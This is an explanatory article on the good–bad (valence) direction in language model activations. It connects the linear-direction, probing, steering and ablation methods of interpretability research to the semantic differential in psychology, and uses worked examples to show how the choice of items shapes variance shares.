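# The good–bad direction in language models: why it carries so much variance and what it confuses

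## Four things "good" can mean, and how a model can hold them as directions

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers. Researchers can often find a single line through the space of these lists with favourable text towards one end and unfavourable text towards the other. This line is the good–bad direction. Similarly, when psychologists ask people to rate words on many scales, a method called the semantic differential, the ratings vary most along a good–bad dimension. In models, researchers have looked for lines that separate pleasant from unpleasant text, true from false statements, and right from wrong conduct.

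The word "good" covers at least four properties. A direction that separates "good" from "bad" in a language model could track any one of them or a blend.

### Sentiment, approval, pleasantness and moral rightness

Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of a text. Approval is a speaker's or model's endorsement of a claim, act or proposal, as when a model answers "true" or "I recommend it". Pleasantness is how good or bad an experience feels to whoever has it. Moral rightness is whether conduct meets a moral standard, regardless of how it feels or who approves. Valence, the loosest term, is how positive or negative something is on a single scale from bad to good, whatever kind of good is meant.

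In most ordinary text, the four meanings of "good" agree. Someone who enjoyed a meal writes warmly about it and recommends the restaurant, and nobody has done anything wrong. The useful cases for measurement are those in which something is good in one sense but not in another.

| Case | Sentiment | Speaker's approval | Pleasantness | Moral rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful sales pitch for an investment fund that does not exist | positive | recommends the fund | pleasant to hear | wrong |
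| A doctor truthfully tells a patient that the cancer has spread | negative | affirms the claim | painful to hear | right |
| A kidney donor gives a grim account of the surgery | negative | stands by the act | painful | right |
| "A dismal compromise, and I'll vote for it" | negative | supports the proposal | unpleasant | depends on the proposal |

Approval needs the most care because it is always approval of something. The doctor affirms the diagnosis but wishes it were false. A direction that tracked approval of claims would put the diagnosis at the good end, while one that tracked tone would put it at the bad end.

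In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) calls sentiment a confounded measure because researchers have used the word for emotional tone, for opinion, and for an undefined good–bad dimension. Burnham hand-labelled 2,390 tweets about politicians for support or opposition, then gave three models three different prompts. Asking for the author's stance recovered the labels best, asking for emotional valence did worst, and asking for "sentiment" fell in between. Burnham estimates that a sentiment prompt labels opinion correctly about two-thirds of the time at most. Newer models may well do better than these 2024 ones, but tone and opinion still differ in tweets, as when people write miserably about the defeat of a candidate they support.

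### Good knives, good burglars and good deeds

Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), compared a red car with a good car. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. Nobody can establish that something is a good car by combining separate findings that it is good and that it is a car, because what counts as good depends on what the thing is. Geach concluded that nothing is just good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind. Calling someone a good burglar, for example, describes a skill without expressing approval. *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) reports that critics of this thesis have converged on two main objections. But even a critic can grant that the standards for a good burglar and a good deed differ, and a single direction scores both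 on the same scale, as if "good" worked like "red".

In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright sorted the uses of the word "good". A good knife has instrumental goodness, a good chess player technical goodness, a good heart (the organ) medical goodness, and a good dinner hedonic goodness, meaning that it is pleasant. A good plan or good news is useful for some purpose. He was certain that these are not species of one generic good, as dog and man are species of mammal, though he admitted that he had no conclusive argument. He also thought that the shared word was not an accident. French *bon*, Russian *dobrij* and Greek *agathos* cover much the same range, which would be unlikely if the shared word were a mere pun. He treated moral goodness as secondary and defined it through what benefits or harms some being.

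Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), shifted attention from goods to the people who value them. She argued that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. We should love some, and respect or be in awe of others. A scale from bad to good records only how much. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) begins its study of language models with Anderson's distinction, using a good deed, a good meal and a good sentence as examples. The study's human raters easily judged morality separately from grammar. On scales from −10 to 10, they gave "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" an average of −7.00 for grammar and 8.66 for morality.

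### From a token to a direction

A model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers, fixed after training. Each layer then adds something to that vector, drawing on the surrounding text. The running total at one token after one layer is called the activation, or hidden state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, each activation has 896 numbers. The embedding of "fail" is the same in every sentence, but its activation can change when "never" comes before it.

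A direction is a vector in this space that a researcher takes to stand for some feature. The simplest recipe needs two groups of texts. Average the activations of the positive group to get $\mu_+$, average those of the negative group to get $\mu_-$, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Dividing $\Delta\mu$ by its length gives a direction $u$ of length 1. The projection of an activation $h$ onto $u$ is the inner product $h \cdot u$, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It measures how far $h$ lies along $u$.

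A two-dimensional example can show how this works and how it goes wrong. In a hypothetical model, each activation has only two numbers, the first following tone and the second following moral rightness. (Real activations don't come with such labels.) The positive group holds two warm accounts of kind deeds, at (5, 2) and (3, 4). The negative group holds two grim accounts of cruel deeds, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The group means are (4, 3) and (0, 0), so $\Delta\mu$ = (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives $u$ = (0.8, 0.6).

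| Text | Activation | Projection onto $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kind deed, warm account | (5, 2) | 5.2 |
| Kind deed, warm account | (3, 4) | 4.8 |
| Cruel deed, grim account | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| Cruel deed, grim account | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Cheerful fraud (not used to build $u$) | (5, −1) | 3.4 |
| Painful duty (not used to build $u$) | (−1, 4) | 1.6 |

The midpoint between the two group means projects to 2.5. A cut-off there sorts the first four texts correctly, but it puts the cheerful fraud on the good side and the painful duty on the bad side. The groups differed in both tone and rightness, so the subtraction picked up both. Tone is a confound, a second property that varies with the one the researcher wants to measure, so the reading may reflect either.

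In this toy model, the mixing comes from the researcher's choice of texts. The model stores tone and rightness as separate numbers, and better-chosen texts would recover them. Entanglement is a harder problem, because the model itself represents two distinct properties in such a way that a change in one shifts the measured value of the other. Cleaner texts alone will not separate them.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built directions like this from templated film reviews in which the reviewer either found the film incredible and enjoyed it or found it horrible and hated it. They used five methods, including difference of means. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. Their similarity to a random direction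 never exceeded 0.03. The direction is therefore not an artefact of one method, but these results don't show which property it represents. In the positive reviews, a warm tone, the reviewer's approval and a pleasant viewing always occur together, so none of the five methods can separate them.

### Principal components and shares of variance

Nobody has to supply labels to find a strong direction. The variance of a set of activations is their average squared distance from their mean. The first principal component is the direction along which that variance is greatest, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on down. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along the components, the first component's share is

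$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_d}$$

For the first four texts in the table, the first principal component points along (0.84, 0.55) and accounts for 76% of the variance. It is almost parallel to $u$, although the calculation used no labels. Adding the cheerful fraud and the painful duty, without changing the model, rotates the first component to (0.91, −0.41), with the fraud at one end and the duty at the other. The share of variance along $u$ drops from 76% to 42%.

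A share of variance therefore always depends on the chosen set of items, so a claim that a direction explains most of the variance is incomplete unless it names the set. The choice of set also mattered for the film reviews, where the first principal component had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the difference of means. This is not very surprising, because the reviews followed a fixed template and varied little except in how positive the words were.

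A component can also have a very large share of the variance without being interesting. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed principal components on emotionally neutral comments in two Qwen2.5 models. At the layers they studied, a single component had more than 99% of the variance. This component also hid the similarity between a valence direction, built from texts labelled with emotions, and a sentiment direction, built from positive and negative tweets. In the smaller model, removing the component from the emotion vectors raised the cosine similarity between the two directions from 0.08 to 0.72.

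### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Its direction can differ from the difference of means. In the toy example, each group scatters along the diagonal between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a probe can cancel that scatter by weighting the two numbers equally. With weights (0.71, 0.71), both kind deeds score 4.95 and both cruel deeds score 0, a cleaner split than $u$ gives. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the general form as $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma_W$ describes the scatter within the groups and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects heavily for the scatter, and a very large one leaves the plain difference of means. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations.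 Khan and colleagues classified tweets as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy from eight emotion projections alone, but they stress that this does not show that the unmodified model uses those projections when it classifies a tweet itself.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha u$. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing film review and added more and more of the negative sentiment direction; the continuations grew steadily more negative and stayed largely coherent. If a direction mixes several properties, steering with it changes all of them. Adding 5 units of $u$ to the cruel deed at (1, −1) moves it to (5, 2), the position of a kind deed with a warm account, so an experimenter who meant to change only the tone has also changed the rightness. The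 best direction for reading a property may also be a poor one for changing it. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for truthfulness shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

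Ablation removes a direction to test what depends on it. The researcher subtracts each activation's projection, $h' = h - (h \cdot u)u$, which leaves nothing along $u$. In the toy example, (5, 2) and (1, −1) both become (0.84, −1.12), so no later layer could distinguish the kind deed from the cruel one. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in a model that was classifying film reviews, it lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Such figures need a control for the size of the removal. When Khan and colleagues removed the space spanned by their eight emotion directions, accuracy on tweets fell by more than 9 percentage points in both models, against less than 1 point for random spaces with the same number of dimensions. But the emotion space also held far more of the activations' magnitude (8.1% in the larger model, against 0.35% for a random space). Once they scaled the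 removals to equal size, removing the emotion space reduced accuracy more than removing a random space by 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger.

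## How human ratings make evaluation the first factor

Principal components can be computed from any table of numbers, and psychologists were extracting dominant directions from questionnaires long before anyone did so with language models. Charles Osgood and George Suci introduced the best known of these questionnaires, the semantic differential, in 1952. Researchers have disputed ever since how much of the good–bad dimension's lead over other dimensions comes from the raters and how much from the choice of questions.

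### From a questionnaire to a factor

The researcher picks a set of concepts and a set of scales, each running between two opposite adjectives. *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity* (Darnell, 1964) reproduces a form with the word TREE above the scales good–bad, happy–sad and large–small. Each scale has seven boxes. A rater who associates the tree equally with both adjectives marks the middle box, and the three boxes on each side mean "slightly", "quite" and "extremely". People can make 10 to 20 of these marks a minute, and their ratings are fairly consistent. Osgood reported a correlation of 0.85 when people repeated the ratings immediately, and another researcher found a median correlation of 0.66 after four weeks.

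The researcher numbers the boxes 1 to 7, assuming that the steps between them are equal, and then correlates every scale with every other. If people mark the same concepts as good and clean, good–bad and clean–dirty have a correlation near 1. If good things are as likely to be large as small, good–bad and large–small have a correlation near 0. For $k$ scales, these correlations fill a $k \times k$ table called the correlation matrix.

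Factor analysis then replaces the many scales with a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for most of the correlations between the scales. A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Researchers usually rotate the factor axes until each scale loads mainly on one factor, then name each factor after the scales with the highest loadings. They choose the names by judgement, because the calculation produces only the loadings. Principal component analysis is similar but divides up all the variance in the ratings, whereas factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variance that the scales share.

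### Osgood's studies at home and abroad

In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Percy Tannenbaum built most of their 50 rating scales from the adjectives that students used most often. To find these adjectives, they read 40 nouns to 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective each noun brought to mind. "Good" and "bad" came up more than twice as often as any other adjective, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were clearly evaluative. One hundred undergraduates then rated 20 concepts, including MOTHER, SIN, BOULDER, TORNADO and AMERICA, on all 50 scales, for a total of 100,000 ratings.

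| Factor | Typical scale | Share of total variance | Share of common variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad | 34% | 69% |
| Potency | strong–weak | 8% | 15% |
| Activity | active–passive | 6% | 13% |

The two columns show each factor's share of two different totals. Total variance is all the variance in the ratings, including noise and variance specific to a single scale. Common variance here is only the part that the extracted factors account for, a little under half of the total. Evaluation therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the common variance but only a third of the total, so quoting the 69% alone makes the factor sound twice as large.

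The scales honest–dishonest, pleasant–unpleasant and beautiful–ugly all loaded above 0.8 on evaluation. The factor therefore combines moral, hedonic and aesthetic goodness, which von Wright kept separate. The students could still tell honesty from beauty, but across these 20 concepts they mostly gave similar ratings on all three scales, and the correlations reflect only that overlap. The list included FRAUD, but no concepts such as a cheerful fraud or a painful duty, for which moral and hedonic ratings might have differed.

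Osgood, William May and Murray Miron extended the work to about 30 language communities in *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975). In each community, teenage boys supplied adjectives for 100 common nouns in their own language. The researchers selected adjectives that were used often and with many nouns, collected their opposites, and had other boys rate the nouns on the resulting scales. Evaluation, potency and activity appeared again. The scales came from local speakers, so the result cannot be a by-product of translating one American list. However, teenage schoolboys are a narrow sample of any culture.

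Davis and O'Neill (1977), in *An Irish Personality Differential*, followed the same principle for descriptions of people. They warned that scales borrowed from another country can mislead even when the two countries share a language, so they asked Irish judges for adjectives describing "My Mother", "A Priest" and others. In the main study, 111 Dubliners rated 35 kinds of person on 67 scales. When Davis and O'Neill analysed 33 scales with high evaluation loadings separately, they found five factors. A single good–bad factor in a broad analysis can therefore combine several kinds of goodness that a narrower analysis separates. In a summary of the study, Agnes Breathnach adds that people may judge someone good and moral without liking them much.

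*Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* reports that, across half a century of studies, three factors capture about 50% of the variance in ratings, and evaluation is the most important of them. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reproduced all three factors in a new survey of 301 words rated on 28 scales.

### How the choice of scales sets the share

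A simple case shows how much these percentages depend on the questionnaire. Suppose every pair of $k$ scales has the same positive correlation $r$. The correlation matrix $R$ then has 1s on the diagonal and $r$ everywhere else. Each scale contributes a variance of 1, so the total variance is $k$.

Now give every scale equal weight, using a vector of ones. Each row of $R$ contains a single 1 and $k-1$ copies of $r$, so

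$$R\mathbf{1} = \bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr)\mathbf{1}$$

Multiplying by $R$ stretches this vector without turning it, which makes it an eigenvector. The stretch factor is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is the variance along that direction. Every direction at right angles to it has the smaller eigenvalue $1-r$. The vector of ones is therefore the first principal component, and its share of the variance is

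$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

Suppose 20 of a questionnaire's 28 scales are evaluative and correlate with one another at 0.5, while the other eight correlate with nothing. The first eigenvalue is $1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$, so evaluation accounts for 10.5/28, or 37.5%, of the variance. If only eight scales are evaluative and the other 20 correlate with nothing, the eigenvalue is $1 + 7 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ and the share falls to 16%, even though the raters and their opinions are the same. The formula gives about 34%, Osgood's figure, for a set of 50 scales in which 24 are evaluative and correlate at 0.7 and the other 26 are unrelated.

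Evaluation comes first in both versions of the example because each unrelated scale accounts for less than 4% of the variance. Only another cluster of correlated scales could displace it. If the questionnaire had eight evaluative scales correlated at 0.5 and 12 potency scales correlated at 0.4, and the two clusters were independent, potency would be the first factor, with an eigenvalue of 5.4 (19% of the variance) against 4.5 for evaluation. The order depends on $(k-1)r$ for each cluster of $k$ scales correlated at $r$, so a researcher can move a factor up by adding near-synonyms to its cluster.

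Osgood didn't hand-pick the adjectives, but took them from students' free associations. Sampling by frequency still gives the most weight to whatever people mention most, and people mention goodness often. Evaluation's share of the variance therefore reflects both how common evaluative adjectives are and how strongly they correlate. That share is arguably a fair picture of how people describe things, but it is weaker evidence that a third of the meaning of a typical word is evaluative.

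Osgood's team also drew 76 scales from *Roget's Thesaurus*, without regard to how often the words are used, and evaluation was again the largest factor. Together with the cross-cultural results, this makes it unlikely that evaluation came first only because of one particular list of scales. Checks like these cannot establish that evaluation always accounts for 34% of the variance in human judgements.

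### How the choice of concepts shapes the factors

The factors depend on which concepts people rate as well as which scales they use. Darnell lists eight concepts that cover every combination of good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. For example, an athlete is good, strong and active, quicksand is bad, strong and passive, and a kitten is good, weak and active. Across these eight, the three scales are uncorrelated, so a factor analysis would find three independent dimensions. If the concepts were football players, boxers, runners and derelicts instead, the three scales would probably rise and fall together.

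Osgood and his colleagues wanted variety, and wrote that they usually tried to "balance off good concepts with bad, strong with weak". This spreads the ratings out along the expected dimensions and keeps those dimensions independent. It is a sensible way to map a wide range of meanings, but dimensions that are independent across the whole collection may not be independent for the individual concepts in it.

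Darnell's example of profit and loss shows how a pooled correlation can mislead. A large profit is good and a large loss is bad, so size can have a correlation of +1 with goodness for PROFIT and −1 for LOSS. Pooling the two sets of ratings gives a correlation of 0. Large–small would then appear unrelated to evaluation, although it determines the evaluation in both cases. Similarly, weight is an advantage for a football player but a handicap for a jockey.

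To see how common this is, Darnell asked people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of 20 concepts on 75 scales. Earlier factor analyses had classified 46 of the scales as non-evaluative, but 44 of those separated best from worst for at least one concept. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because each scale was tested on 20 concepts. At a 5% threshold, a scale with no evaluative content would pass at least one of 20 independent tests 64% of the time. But people also ranked the scales by their importance for judging six of the concepts, and the scales that separated best from worst more reliably tended to rank higher, which chance would not explain.

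When people rate a narrow set of concepts, the usual factors regularly split or merge. Osgood, Ware and Morris (1961) had American students rate statements about how to live and found that evaluation, potency and activity merged into a single factor, which they named "successfulness". In a study of jobs, Harry Triandis found separate factors for objective and subjective job evaluation, while potency and activity merged into a minor factor.

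*Passive victim*, a more recent study of the labels that people apply to women who were raped, used 15 scales and found one main factor in its English-speaking sample. The factor's eigenvalue was 6.91, or 46.1% of the variance (6.91/15), which is the share the eigenvalue formula gives if every pair of scales correlates at 0.42. The factor blended evaluation, potency and activity, which could not be told apart for these few concepts. Its share is therefore not evidence that evaluation was stronger here than in Osgood's study, where evaluation accounted for 34%.

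### The halo effect

Raters themselves can also make ratings correlate. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), Edward Thorndike examined officers' ratings of aviation cadets. Ratings of physique had average correlations of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these were too high and too even to reflect the cadets themselves. He concluded that officers formed a general impression of a man as good or inferior and let it influence every separate judgement. He called this tendency a halo.

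Correlations alone cannot prove that an overall impression shapes ratings of specific traits, since fit men might really be better leaders. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested this by showing students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke with a European accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The man and his accent were the same in both, so the difference came from the overall impression.

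A halo adds the same quantity to many scales, which raises $r$ and with it the first factor's share. Averaging over raters before computing the correlations cancels impressions that differ from one rater to the next but leaves shared ones, such as the low opinion almost everybody has of tornadoes. Darnell reports that when Osgood, Ware and Morris averaged this way, they found the same pattern of loadings, and the factors accounted for a much larger proportion of the variance.

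Scales that make no literal sense for a concept may also produce a halo effect. A rater asked how honest a boulder is has to mark the scale on some other basis. Darnell describes a study of theatre concepts by Raymond Smith in which the best available measure of the first factor was a scale that the subjects could neither apply nor interpret. A plausible explanation is that they marked it according to whether they liked the concept. If so, part of the evaluation factor comes from scales that raters could answer only by how much they liked the concept.

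### Peabody's method for separating evaluation from description

Most trait words both describe and evaluate. When we call someone "bold", we mean that they take risks and that we approve. A scale from bold to timid varies both the description and the evaluation, so a high correlation between two such scales could come from either. Dean Peabody dealt with this in *Trait Inferences* (1967) by choosing words in sets of four.

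| | Takes risks | Avoids risks |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | bold | cautious |
| Unfavourable | rash | timid |

Peabody told people that someone had one of these traits and asked what else that person was likely to be. Suppose the person is cautious and the choice is between bold and timid. People should choose bold if they infer good traits from good traits, and timid if they go by what the words describe. Peabody's subjects mostly went by the description. He argued that earlier studies had found such a large evaluation factor because their scales set a favourable description against an unfavourable one. Rosenberg and Olshan (1970) disputed the small role this left for evaluation. The experiment does concern inferences between traits, and a person who is both cautious and bold would be close to a contradiction.

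Suppose a rater scores how well each of the four words fits a colleague, from 1 to 7: bold 6, rash 5, cautious 3, timid 2. The favourable words (bold and cautious) average 4.5 and the unfavourable ones 3.5, a difference of 1. The risk-taking words (bold and rash) average 5.5 and the risk-avoiding ones 2.5, a difference of 3. So the rater sees the colleague as a definite risk-taker and mildly approves. A single scale from bold to timid would have combined both judgements into one high score, with no way to separate them.

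### Valence, arousal and dominance

In the 1970s, Albert Mehrabian and James Russell adapted Osgood's three factors to emotion. Evaluation became pleasure, which later authors mostly call valence. Activity became arousal, from calm to excited, and potency became dominance, from submissive or controlled to powerful. The three are now standard coordinates for the emotional meaning of words. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) uses them as reference axes because they are well validated, few in number and easy to interpret, but doesn't claim that they cover all psychological meaning.

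The method changed along with the name. Osgood had people rate words on dozens of scales and found the dimensions afterwards, whereas later surveys ask directly about valence, arousal and dominance. For his lexicon of about 20,000 English words and phrases, Saif Mohammad (2018) showed people four terms at a time and asked which was highest and which was lowest on one dimension. The instructions explained high valence with words such as happiness, pleasure, satisfaction and hopefulness, and none of the words given was moral. A valence score from this lexicon is therefore closer to pleasantness than Osgood's evaluation factor, whose strongest scales included honesty and fairness.

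If the three dimensions were independent, their scores would not correlate. Warriner and colleagues (2013) collected ratings for nearly 14,000 words and found a correlation of 0.72 between valence and dominance. Mohammad suspected that those raters had not properly understood the difference between the two. He found a lower correlation of 0.49 and described the dimensions as only slightly correlated.

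### Power and danger as an alternative

In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021) argue instead that the correlations are real, and they blame researchers for treating Osgood's results as fixed inputs. They argue that when a survey asks only for three dimensions, researchers still have to check with a factor analysis that people used those dimensions as intended.

They applied this check to Mohammad's 20,006 terms. The first component, which they called goodness, was 0.86 × valence − 0.15 × arousal + 0.48 × dominance and accounted for 55.6% of the variance. The second, aggression, consisted mostly of arousal and dominance and accounted for 35.3%. The third, structure, accounted for the remaining 9.1% and had "protocol" and "corporation" at one end and "confetti" and "popcorn" at the other.

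They then rotated the first two axes by 45 degrees. Power is goodness plus aggression, and danger is aggression minus goodness, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to keep the scale the same. On the new axes, goodness is the diagonal that combines high power with low danger. "Success" lies almost exactly along the power axis and "murderer" along the danger axis.

The rotated axes explain no more variance in total than the original ones. Power and danger account for 45.5% each, the average of the shares for goodness and aggression, and the rotation brings back a correlation of −0.22 between them. Dodds and colleagues give two other arguments for the rotated axes. First, the 20 terms furthest from the centre all line up with power or danger. Second, when they weighted words by how often people use them, in seven collections ranging from Jane Austen's novels to Twitter, the distributions matched the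 new axes better. Common words lean towards safety and are fairly balanced between weak and powerful. Earlier researchers had found that language favours positive words, which Dodds and colleagues explain as a side effect of the preference for safe ones.

This is a good argument for describing word use in terms of power and danger. It is a weaker argument against treating evaluation as the first factor, because goodness is still the direction of greatest variance across the lexicon, and rotating the axes only redescribes the plane that contains it. The analysis also starts from only three scales, valence, arousal and dominance, so it could not have revealed a dimension that they leave out.

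Even the exact position of goodness depends on how the scores are scaled. The valence scores in this lexicon are more spread out than the others and contribute 44.4% of the total variance, against about 28% each for arousal and dominance. Osgood used correlations, which give every scale equal variance. Doing the same here, with the correlations that Dodds and colleagues publish, produces a first component that combines valence and dominance almost equally and explains about 50% of the variance. This component correlates at about 0.94 with both goodness and power, so with only three scales, neither name clearly fits the first dimension better.

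In *Essence of meaning*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Shackleton (2026) welcomed the proposal, noting that members of a primate group would have good reason to attend to danger and social dominance. But he thought the smallest dimension might be better described as running from animate to inanimate.

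## How far valence dominates the variance inside language models

Researchers can apply the semantic differential to a language model by replacing each rating scale with a direction in the model's embeddings and each rating with a projection onto that direction. Evaluation then explains the most variance in the projections, much as it does in human ratings. But as with questionnaires, researchers have to choose the words and scales, and the chosen projections contain only a small part of the variance inside the model.

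### Twenty-eight scales in an embedding matrix

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline started from a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 40 scales. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers kept the 301 words that the models store as a single token and dropped 12 scales that were near-duplicates, were too noisy or had too few antonyms, which left 28.

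For each remaining scale they collected ten pairs of antonyms. For kind–cruel, they subtracted the embedding of "cruel" from that of "kind", divided the result by its length, did the same for the other nine pairs, and averaged:

$$d_f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^-\rVert}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair $j$. Dividing by the length gives every pair the same weight, and averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one pair. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and $d_f$. The scores depend only on the fixed embeddings, because no text passes through the model at this stage.

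In Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the survey ratings, depending on the scale. The relationships between scales matched the survey more closely. For example, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and the embedding scores for soft and kind rise together too. Across all pairs of scales, the correlations in the 12-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the survey. This fell only to 0.73 when the embedding correlations were computed over the model's whole vocabulary, so the match does not depend much on which words the survey used. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

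The first three principal components of the 301 × 28 table of scores together accounted for 40–55% of its variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated, each component would account for about 3.6%, though chance correlations among only 301 words would raise the first to roughly 6%. Good–bad had the highest loading on the first component in all three Gemma models. The second component was closer to vibrancy than to Osgood's potency, and ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery". The third was roughly activity.

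Three components together account for the 40–55%, so the good–bad component accounts for only part of it. More importantly, the figure is a share of the variance of 28 chosen projections, not of the full embeddings. These models' embeddings have more than 1,000 dimensions, and 28 directions can span at most 28 of them. If an embedding had 2,800 dimensions that all varied equally, the 28 directions would cover 1% of the variance.

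Overlapping scales also raise the first component's share of the variance, as near-synonyms do in a questionnaire, even if the embeddings themselves vary no more in that direction than in others.

### Whitening and the side effects of steering

A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a model could represent kind–cruel and soft–hard separately. Many pairs of the 28 directions were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities below 0.05. But many other pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, and these followed the survey correlations, with a correlation of 0.76.

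One way to remove the overlap is whitening, which multiplies every embedding by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. An axis with variance 9 shrinks to a third of its size, and one with variance 0.01 grows tenfold. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so none dominates. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They concluded that the overlap is part of what the words mean to people and that removing it distorts the representation. This is plausible, but whitening also magnifies low-variance directions, including any noise in them, and that alone could lower the correlations.

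They also tested whether the overlap affects a model's answers. They asked each model whether it associated a word, such as "winter", more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked again. This made the models more likely to associate "winter" with "kind".

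Such a side effect should grow with the cosine similarity between the two directions. Moving a distance $\alpha$ along one unit direction shifts the projection onto another by $\alpha\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. With $\alpha = 0.35$, the shift is 0.105 of the embedding's length at a cosine of 0.3 and less than 0.02 at a cosine of 0.05. In all three models, the side effects on the answers grew in proportion to the cosine similarity, and they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. The formula covers only the shift in the input, but the experiment shows that this shift survives the later layers and reaches the answer. Anyone who steers along one evaluative scale should therefore expect to move the others.

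### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) tested whether valence also accounts for the most variance in a model's activations once it has processed a text. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude wrote short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories.

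The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through, they averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. Finally, they computed the principal components of activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of them to cover half of the variance, and removed those from the emotion vectors.

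The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along the first component correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

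Averaging over 1,200 stories removes most differences in topic and wording from the emotion vectors, and subtracting the mean removes whatever all the emotions share. The 26% is therefore a share of the differences between average stories about different emotions. Even within those differences, 59% of the variance lies outside the first two components. The correlation of 0.81 means that human ratings of pleasure account for about 66% ($0.81^2$) of the variation along the first component. If the 45 rated emotions are typical, rated pleasure accounts for about 17% of the total variance through that component ($0.26 \times 0.66$).

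Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result particularly surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the same stories might show a similar structure. They don't suggest that emotions are represented more strongly than other concepts, and they stress that the vectors don't imply that the model feels anything.

### Replications in open models

The closest replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), used Gemma-2-27B, a base model with no further training to act as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories to the same design and kept every published setting, without tuning them to make Gemma's results match Claude's. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated at 0.72 with human valence ratings. A leading valence axis therefore doesn't require assistant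 training. But Claude wrote the stories in both studies, so both describe how a model represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

The words in the stories explain a good part of this. When Hollowell built the emotion vectors from Gemma's fixed token embeddings, before any layer had combined the words, their correlation with valence was already 0.48. The correlation with arousal was 0.18 at that stage and rose to 0.67 by the layer used for the main analysis. The 0.67 held only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

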